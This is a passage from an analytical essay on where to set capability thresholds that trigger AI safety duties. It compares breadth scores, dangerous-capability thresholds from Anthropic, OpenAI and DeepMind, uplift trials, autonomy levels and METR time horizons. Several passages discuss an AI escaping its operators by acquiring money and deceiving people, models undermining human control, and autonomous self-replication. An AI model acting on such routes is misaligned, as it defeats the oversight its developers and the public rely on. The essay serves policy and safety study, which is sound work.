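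- Profile stability is whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses after a delay, with rephrased questions or with fewer tools.
- Durable learning is how much newly taught material it retains after one, three and seven days, without access to the earlier conversation.
- Error decay is how far it reduces its mistakes over repeated attempts with feedback.

The overall stability score is the geometric mean of these measures. Reynolds sets three tiers of safety duties based on both breadth and stability, though the thresholds are only illustrative.

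| Tier | Weighted breadth | Overall stability | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | above 60% | above 0.75 | quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | above 75% | above 0.85 | independent audits, outside attempts to find failures, and published results |
| C | above 90% | above 0.90 | comprehensive controls, including limits on deployment |

Tier B also requires a durable-learning score above 0.7 after three days, and Tier C requires all three stability measures to pass thresholds based on human performance.

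Reynolds's illustrative weights don't solve the memory problem. They lower the weight on storing long-term memories from the original 10% to 7%, and give reasoning 14%. Applied to GPT-5's domain scores, they raise its total from 57% to about 64%, which is enough breadth for Tier A.

The stability requirement would then almost certainly keep GPT-5 out of Tier A. Even with perfect scores for profile stability and error decay, a system would need a durable-learning score above about 0.42 (0.75³) to pass, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. This may be a good reason to deny that it has general intelligence, but it is a poor reason to exempt it from safety duties, because a model that forgets every conversation can still explain to each new user how to make a virus.

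Reynolds argues that these tiers are hard to game because a company can't easily fake both breadth and stability. This makes it harder to inflate a score, perhaps to advertise having built AGI, but a company facing safety duties would want a low score and could get one by leaving out long-term memory. Reynolds would also score systems with their tools degraded or removed, which helps show whether an ability belongs to the model itself, although an attacker would use the tools.

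The software used to run a model can make a very large difference to its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, systems explore unfamiliar environments and work out what to do.

### Does breadth make a system more dangerous?

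The best argument for using breadth as a trigger is that nobody can list everything people will do with a general model. The maker of a transcription program can test it on different accents and in noisy rooms, but the maker of a general model would have to consider medicine, hacking, fraud, chemistry and many uses no one has thought of. Burden and Hernández-Orallo also expect risk to rise with generality, partly because safety guarantees take longer to construct for a system that does many things.

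A broad system can also combine skills. Hendrycks and colleagues note that complex tasks rarely use only one cognitive domain. To carry out a biological attack, an attacker might have to choose a pathogen, obtain materials, follow a laboratory procedure and work out why it failed. If a system helps with only one of these steps, the attacker must find the other skills elsewhere. Loss of control probably requires even more breadth, since to escape its operators, an AI might have to write software, obtain money and deceive people.

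The effect on accidents is less clear. People will use a broad system in more places, including some where nobody has tested it. But at a given level of difficulty, a system without gaps is easier to predict. An office assistant that handles every simple request is safer than one that handles most of them but unexpectedly deletes the calendar when asked to move a meeting. Burden and Hernández-Orallo similarly argue that it is reassuring to know an assistant will work on all easy tasks.

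The main argument against measuring breadth is that one ability may be enough for a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues separate AGI from "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and from "Cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. If one arrives first, a trigger set at general intelligence will be too late.

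Biological design models are the most worrying narrow case. The Commission's guidelines don give a biological example, but they do describe a weather model that falls outside the general-purpose rules, even though it was trained with 10^24 operations, because it does only a narrow range of tasks and doesn't generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only proposes protein sequences would probably fall outside the rules for the same reasons. Biologists write these sequences in letters, so they could be called text, but the model couldn't use those letters to hold a conversation or reason about other subjects. The Commission gave language a special place because it can be used in those ways.

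A narrow biological model with exceptional ability may still need a skilled user, which limits its danger. A general model can reduce that need by operating the narrow model, explaining its output and helping with the laboratory work. Assessing the two models separately could underestimate the danger of both, so testers should give general models access to the specialist tools that an attacker could plausibly obtain.

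Like the overall level on the Levels of AGI grid, a total score hides exceptional skills. A system that gets 5% in all ten domains has the same total as one that gets 10% in five domains and nothing in the others, although the second might be far more useful to an attacker. Each domain's score is also capped at 10%, which a system earns by matching a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics. GPT-6 Astra could not earn more, even though it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to AGI Society. If hacking or virology were a domain, its score would stop rising just as the ability became most dangerous.

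Stricter definitions of general intelligence make this worse. Geometric means and stability requirements lower a system's score for its weaknesses, but an attacker can still use its strengths. A definition that rightly withholds the label "AGI" from an uneven system may therefore be a worse trigger for safety duties than a crude one.

Breadth is still a good reason to require many different tests, because a developer can't know in advance which dangerous skills a general model has learned. The results of those tests are a better basis than breadth for deciding which safeguards the model needs. The rules need a separate criterion for narrow models in dangerous fields, since no breadth threshold will cover them.

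### Where the four test cases fall

The design tool is at the bottom of this axis because it would score close to zero across the ten cognitive domains. A breadth threshold low enough to include it would also include chess engines and weather models. Generality is therefore the worst axis so far for this case, since measuring performance at least captures that the tool is exceptionally good at something.

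The chatbot ranks near the top for generality, because it matches a median skilled adult on most tasks. It would almost certainly count as general-purpose under EU law, so its developer would have the information duties. This seems reasonable, since people will use it in ways its developer did not foresee. But breadth alone can't distinguish it from a model that does the same range of tasks at an expert level and would give an attacker much more help.

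The administrator agent's tier depends on its generality, which has little to do with how dangerous it is. If the agent runs on a small general language model, that model may well count as general-purpose, but the resulting duties fall mainly on the company that trained the model, not on the customer who gave the agent full rights. If the customer switched to a model that could only administer servers, the agent would drop to a low tier even though it could still delete everything on those servers.

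In the two-version release, both versions have the same underlying breadth, and their scores would differ only slightly if a regulator tested them as users receive them. Suppose the test covers 1,000 kinds of task, and the public version refuses 20 that involve dangerous biology or hacking. Its score falls by at most two percentage points, although those 20 tasks are the reason for having two versions.

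## Dangerous capabilities: performance on a few harmful tasks

Most leading AI developers tie their main safety duties to a model's performance on a few harmful tasks, not to its overall performance or breadth. They list the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and set a separate threshold for each. A model that crosses the threshold for biological weapons needs safeguards against biological misuse, however well or badly it performs on other tasks.

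### From threat model to safeguard

To set such a threshold, a developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. It places the threshold at the ability that would remove that obstacle. It then chooses tests for that ability and decides which safeguards a model with that ability needs.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The current definitions are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still the newest version Anthropic listed on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The policy is voluntary, but Anthropic uses the same two definitions in its separate compliance framework.

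A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

CB-2 concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The threat comes from a well-resourced team, which might have millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The team cannot succeed without recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace that specialist, from designing the weapon to spreading it.

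A footnote sets the baseline for CB-2 as a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. This fixed baseline captures small increases in risk that add up over time. If each year's model raises a team's chance of success by two percentage points, none looks dangerous compared with the previous year's model, but after five years the chance has risen by ten points.

For a CB-1 model, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections. These protections include classifiers (AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security for the model's weights. For a CB-2 model, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

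The policy also recommends standards for the whole industry, and these differ more between the two thresholds. At CB-1, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. At CB-2, the argument must also cover well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these standards unilaterally. Under its own plan, Anthropic would widen the filters when a model crosses CB-2 but would not necessarily make the weights harder to steal, even though well-resourced teams are more capable of stealing them.

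### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's abilities and safeguards, gives results for both thresholds. Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards for the CB-1 tests and most of the work with human experts, so that refusals would not lower the scores.

| Automated test | Threshold | Result Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
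|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | at least the expert average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades manufacturers' screening | CB-1 | all five criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 pathogen of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | above it |
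| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | better than a specialised protein model | better |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross CB-1 and, as with earlier models, treats it as if it does. The company plans to drop the DNA test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work.

A low score on the CB-2 tests would be evidence that a model is below the threshold, but a high score cannot establish that the model has crossed it. Anthropic calls each test necessary but insufficient, since predicting how a sequence will behave is only one step towards a new weapon. The decision therefore depended mostly on people who worked with the model.

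Experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, which would mean its insights were comparable to a world-leading expert's.

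In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. This is fairly strong evidence that generalists with the model can make up for missing expertise, at least in planning.

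Anthropic nevertheless judged the model to be below CB-2. It rarely produced new ideas, tended to accept a user's poor framing of a problem, sometimes misreported what published studies had found, and wrote laboratory plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff. But the company gave it wider biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5 have. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic had done the same with Mythos 5, and proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular obstacles.

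An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2. It objects that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged the help with chemical weapons. With so few raters, one chemist's score of 0 could easily reflect how that person used the model. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no preliminary third-party check of the biological and chemical findings.

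The next model, Mythos 5.2, did somewhat better in November, and Anthropic again decided it had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a similar exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it.

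### What an uplift study measures

Both thresholds concern uplift: how much more a person can achieve with the AI than with the other means available. In its simplest form, uplift is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the AI and other means) − P(success with other means alone)

Researchers estimate it by randomly assigning people to two groups, giving only one group the AI, and setting both the same task. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who do not. The task must be a harmless stand-in for the real one.

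*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an unusually realistic trial in which 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only four or five successes in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the full sequence, and the group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much Mythos 5.2 would help a novice. The trial does show that a model's high score on virology questions does not measure its uplift in a laboratory.

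Anthropic included two uplift trials in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. But in the crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5.1, every team had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with generalists and could not show what either group would have done unaided. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people may misjudge how they would have managed without a tool they have just used.

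### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one could open new routes. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

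In biology, High is close to CB-1. A model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. CB-2 has no equivalent of this second condition, in which the model replaces the whole team and not only its specialist.

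In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical classification, for Astra's cybersecurity ability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The threshold requires both skill and independence, so a model that found the same flaws but needed an expert's direction at every step would not meet it.

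OpenAI tests biological capabilities separately. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has one set of tests for High biological capabilities and another for Critical ones. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers OpenAI's model for the life sciences. The tests include fixing laboratory procedures, predicting what proteins do, and predicting whether virus shells will assemble, which Anthropic also tests.

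Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it. The third version, published in September 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and discusses models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the threshold for weapons if it would help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's because it includes the harm that would result.

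The company also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. An alert leads to closer testing and gives the developer time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's biological thresholds lack a similar intermediate warning.

### Tripwires and the case for this axis

Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) gives criteria for choosing which abilities should have thresholds. A tripwire capability is one whose appearance should cause a developer to adopt strong safeguards, even costly ones. Karnofsky proposes five conditions:

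1. A plausible threat model connects the ability to harm.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the harm could be very great.
4. The description of the ability is specific enough to guide the design of tests.
5. Models might acquire the ability fairly soon.

The second condition is less obvious than the others. If a safeguard is cheap and easy, developers can adopt it for every model, and no one needs to decide which models have crossed a threshold. The fifth is about priorities, because developers learn little from preparing detailed tests for an ability that may be decades away.

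CB-1 meets all five conditions reasonably well, while CB-2 is weaker on the fourth. A tester can ask a model to design an RNA sequence, but "taking the place of a world-leading specialist" involves months of deciding what to try and what to abandon, which a short test cannot reproduce.

The main argument for this axis is that it measures the skills an attacker needs. A model raises the risk of harm mainly by supplying skills the attacker lacks, and performance on ordinary tasks and breadth are only indirect evidence of whether it has them. A threshold on a specific skill also helps the developer choose a safeguard. If a model crosses the biological threshold, the developer knows to filter biological requests, whereas a high overall score does not identify what to filter.

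The developer must still decide how much to filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much legitimate work. It continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. A classification also has no effect if the developer fails to apply the safeguard. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months. Anthropic had already decided that such filters were necessary, so a better threshold would not have prevented this failure.

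### Threats that nobody listed

A model may cause harm in a way that no threshold covers. The companies' lists of thresholds differ, so at most one can be complete. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's policy has none, although the company restricts Fable's help with hacking. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, while the other two companies' thresholds do not.

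Developers can reply that they add to their lists as they learn. Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to explain how the company chooses the threats it assesses, and the company has revised its thresholds several times, including CB-2 in May 2026. This is a good reply for dangers that appear gradually. But somebody has to notice a danger before it can be listed, and a developer that tests only for listed abilities is unlikely to notice new ones. Broader testing helps, but the developer still won't know in advance which results should cause alarm.

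People may also find new, harmful uses for abilities that looked harmless. Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually work out how to overcome the weaknesses that keep models below CB-2, and doubts that Anthropic's tests will reveal this beforehand.

### How hard the testers try

As on the Remote Labor Index, a model's score depends on elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability with good tools, skilled prompting and a sufficient budget. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability.

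The RNA test of Mythos 5.1 raises the same doubt. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The outside review prices those tokens at $50 and a comparable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic also tested the model separately with eight earlier attempts and their scores, up to 24 hours of tool use and twice as many tokens. Its results improved on every measure, so the standard test did not show its full ability.

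Even small changes in test software can change which model lands in a higher tier. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the older version of the virology questions, but they scored 0.55 and 0.59 under the updated version. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and both models are far above the experts' score of 0.221. But a threshold of 0.57 would have put only Opus 5 in the higher tier under the older version and only Mythos 5 under the updated one.

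Testers can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. They can match the effort they expect from attackers, as Anthropic's 2024 rules required, and publish how the score changes as the testing budget grows. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, a low score is weak evidence of safety. Outside testers would also help, because a high score would not impose safety duties on them. Where doubt remains, a developer can assume that the model has the ability, as Anthropic does for CB-1. The exact score then matters less, but developers will restrict some harmless models unnecessarily.

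### Who the user is

The same model gives different people different amounts of uplift. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found errors of scale and guessed doses in its answers. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while others included them in their plans. An expert may therefore get more from the model than a novice, but an expert also already knows much of what it can explain.

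The number of possible users matters too. If a model raises the chance of success from 0 to 1% for 1,000 novices who each attempt an attack, it adds ten expected successes. If it raises the chance from 20% to 50% for ten expert teams, it adds only three, although each might do far more damage. An average uplift across both groups would hide this difference.

Anthropic's answer is to specify the user in each threshold, so that CB-1 covers novices and CB-2 covers well-resourced teams. This is better than using an average, but some people fit neither description, such as a trained scientist without a rich backer, who has more skill than CB-1 assumes and fewer resources than CB-2 assumes. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons.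 Safeguards that apply to all users would still cover people between the two tiers, so once those safeguards are active, the gap matters more for classifying the model than for protecting the public.

### The four test cases and their dangerous capabilities

The design tool should score high on this axis because its one ability is dangerous, but Anthropic's wording might not cover it. The tool alone would give little help to the novices in CB-1. It would not reach CB-2 either, because designing a protein is only part of the specialist's work. A regulator could set a threshold on biological design, or test the tool together with a general model. With either change, this axis would cover the tool without covering chess engines.

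The chatbot's tier depends on its results in biology and other dangerous fields, which its median overall level does not reveal. If its advice would significantly help a novice make a weapon, it needs filters even though it has no tools. Another chatbot with the same overall level but little knowledge of virology would not need them. The axis correctly separates the two chatbots if the testers try hard enough to find the knowledge.

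The administrator agent would probably fall below every threshold for weapons or cyberattacks because its model is only modestly capable. Its main danger is an accident, which requires no skill in either area. Thresholds low enough to include this agent would also include almost every other model, so a better test cannot solve the problem.

The models in the two-version release are again in the same tier, and only their safeguards differ. Anthropic's CB-1 protections allow exemptions for trusted users, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. This arrangement is sensible, but the tier does not determine how carefully the developer must check applicants or what they may do with access.

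## Autonomy: how far a system acts without people

Autonomy is how far a system pursues a task without human direction or approval. A tier scheme has to specify whether it measures ability (how long and difficult a task the system can finish unaided) or permission (which actions its operator lets it take unapproved). Evaluators can measure ability by testing the model, but they have to check the operator's settings to find out what it is permitted to do.

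### Six levels of permission

Morris and colleagues use a grid for performance and generality and a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people and a system divide the work.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Ability that would probably make it practical | A risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | a person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none | none |
| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and automates small parts | checking grammar | Competent narrow system | people lose skills |
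| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarising documents | Expert narrow or Emerging general system | too much trust |
| 3: Collaborator | a person and AI work as equals | training with a chess program | Expert narrow or Competent general system | attachment to the AI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts | scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert general system | mass job losses |
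| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | a personal assistant that acts alone | Exceptional or Superhuman general system | misaligned goals |

Morris and colleagues argue that a more capable model makes higher levels of autonomy practical, but designers and users still choose which level to use. They may keep a very capable system at a low level to teach a beginner, to examine a student, or because a mistake would do too much harm.

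In this scheme, unlocking is a prediction about when an arrangement will work well enough for people to adopt it. It does not prevent a company from giving a weak model full autonomy. Morris and colleagues also assume that a Level 5 system acts as people would want without continuous oversight and consults them when needed. An unreliable agent that runs unsupervised has the permissions of Level 5 but does not behave as that level assumes. A law that used this scale would need to define the top level by permissions alone, or it might not cover some of the most dangerous deployments.

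### Levels defined by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, goes further in separating autonomy from ability. It treats autonomy as a design decision by developers about how far an agent should operate without its user. In its example, one agent helps to produce a research report with the same model and tools throughout, and only the user's role changes.

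- L1, operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a page the user has open.
- L2, collaborator: both of them plan and do parts of the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over.
- L3, consultant: the agent plans and leads, and asks the user for advice and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
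- L4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- L5, observer: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

The difference between L3 and L4 can be small. An L3 agent might ask what the finished report should look like, while an L4 agent would propose a bulleted document and wait for a yes or no.

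These levels describe how the agent involves its user, not what it can access. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run at L5 and do little harm. The "user" may be another AI agent. If one model approves another model's actions, the second model could count as L4 even though no person has approved anything. A safety duty based on these levels should therefore count only human users.

### Autonomy certificates

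Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, should certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

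They suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a chosen pass mark, a user gives it a little help, such as approvals, and then progressively more until it passes. For example, if the pass mark is 80% and an agent completes 60% of the tasks alone, 70% with approvals and 85% when the user also gives advice, it is an L3 agent.

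This procedure fits awkwardly with their definition because it measures how much help the agent needs, which is an ability. It does not show that the agent will wait for that help. An agent that needs advice to succeed may carry on without it and fail, which is the behaviour a certificate ought to rule out. The certifying body would also need to test whether the agent stops where it is supposed to.

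A lower autonomy level may not mean much less risk. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that earns money by itself with an L4 agent that fails to do so alone. If a user can get the L4 agent to succeed with one simple approval, the two are about equally risky. They use this example to criticise company frameworks that test only whether a model can complete a task without help.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

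The best-known measure of the ability to work unaided is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff estimate it:

1. They collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which a computer can score.
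2. They pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, and usually take an average of the successful times as the length of each task.
3. They give the model tools and run it six times on each task, then check for runs in which it cheated.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic, and it uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write it is

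P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and *k* is 1. On a two-hour task, *t*/*H* is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. On a 30-minute task it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, and on an eight-hour task it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

The same model would have a 99% horizon of only about 73 seconds. A regulator worried about an agent deleting records would care more about that figure than about the two-hour horizon, but METR doesn't report it. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

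A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a manager who checks in once a day might find a week's worth of human work finished, along with any mistakes in it.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

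### How long the horizon is now

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

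| Model | METR published the estimate | Approximate time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | one working week |

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, systems will take about a year to reach a threshold set at ten times the current best.

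The individual values are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Thresholds of eight hours and 40 hours both fall inside that range, so the test couldn't reliably show whether the model had crossed either. The interval was wide because the test had few very long tasks and models could already complete nearly all of its tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, which should help, though human times are hardest to establish for such tasks.

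ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the effect of errors in those human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a measured 40 hours could really be 17 or 92. That uncertainty is acceptable for forecasting, since the trend stays the same, but not for a law that attaches duties to a horizon of 40 hours.

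The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tiers set at those three horizons would be unevenly spaced in difficulty.

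A larger doubt is whether the horizon applies outside METR's tasks. Most jobs require dealing with other people and can't be scored automatically, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

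*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, and some from requests that nobody could have completed. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the horizon is a poor guide to how long an ordinary employer could leave an agent alone. It is better evidence about well-defined technical work, which includes much of hacking.

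### Scoring ability and permission separately

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, describes how the company gives each AI system one score for what it can do and another for what it is allowed to do.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | returns a result when called | does one limited task each time a person starts it |
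| 2 | reasons well enough to advise people | gives advice, and people carry it out |
| 3 | plans and uses tools to complete a set task | acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo its actions or other protection |
| 4 | plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | acts within fixed limits without approval for each step |
| 5 | runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting | acts under policies set in advance, without routine human involvement |

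Reviewers first score a system's capability, which limits the permission level it can have. A system scored C4, for example, can have a permission level of A4 at most. The reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given permission level is acceptable and lower the level if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues give two examples from their company. The first system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is C4 because it can plan the whole repair from a general request. The company runs it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions, because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3, but the company lets it only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down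 a well.

With two scores, the company can change a permission without retesting the model. It could move the data system down to A2 after an incident, or give it more freedom once the tools for undoing its work improve. The method also treats a group of agents as one system. Each agent in the data system is only C3, but together they plan and complete work that none of them could do alone.

The cap is useful for identifying systems that have been given more freedom than their ability justifies, such as a C3 agent running at A5. But a strict cap would be too simple for law. A spam filter is only C1 because all it does is recognise patterns, yet it moves messages all day without anyone starting it each time, and this is usually harmless. Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. They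 leave for later work whether different teams would give the same system the same scores. Their two examples, which they chose themselves, can show that the method is workable but not that it prevents accidents.

### Why Anthropic demoted its replication threshold

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". This is roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, obtain the money or computing power to keep running, and deal with obstacles as they arise. A model that crossed the threshold would have needed the stricter safeguards of the ASL-3 standard.

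In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer apply them automatically. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3.

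The reasoning is plausible. ASL-3 consists largely of filters against weapons requests and protection against theft, and neither does much about a model that can rent a server and install software on it. That ability alone doesn't give a model a reason to escape or a way to cause great harm afterwards. But a company that relaxes its own trigger weakens the main benefit of choosing thresholds in advance, and outsiders had only Anthropic's word that the original level was too low.

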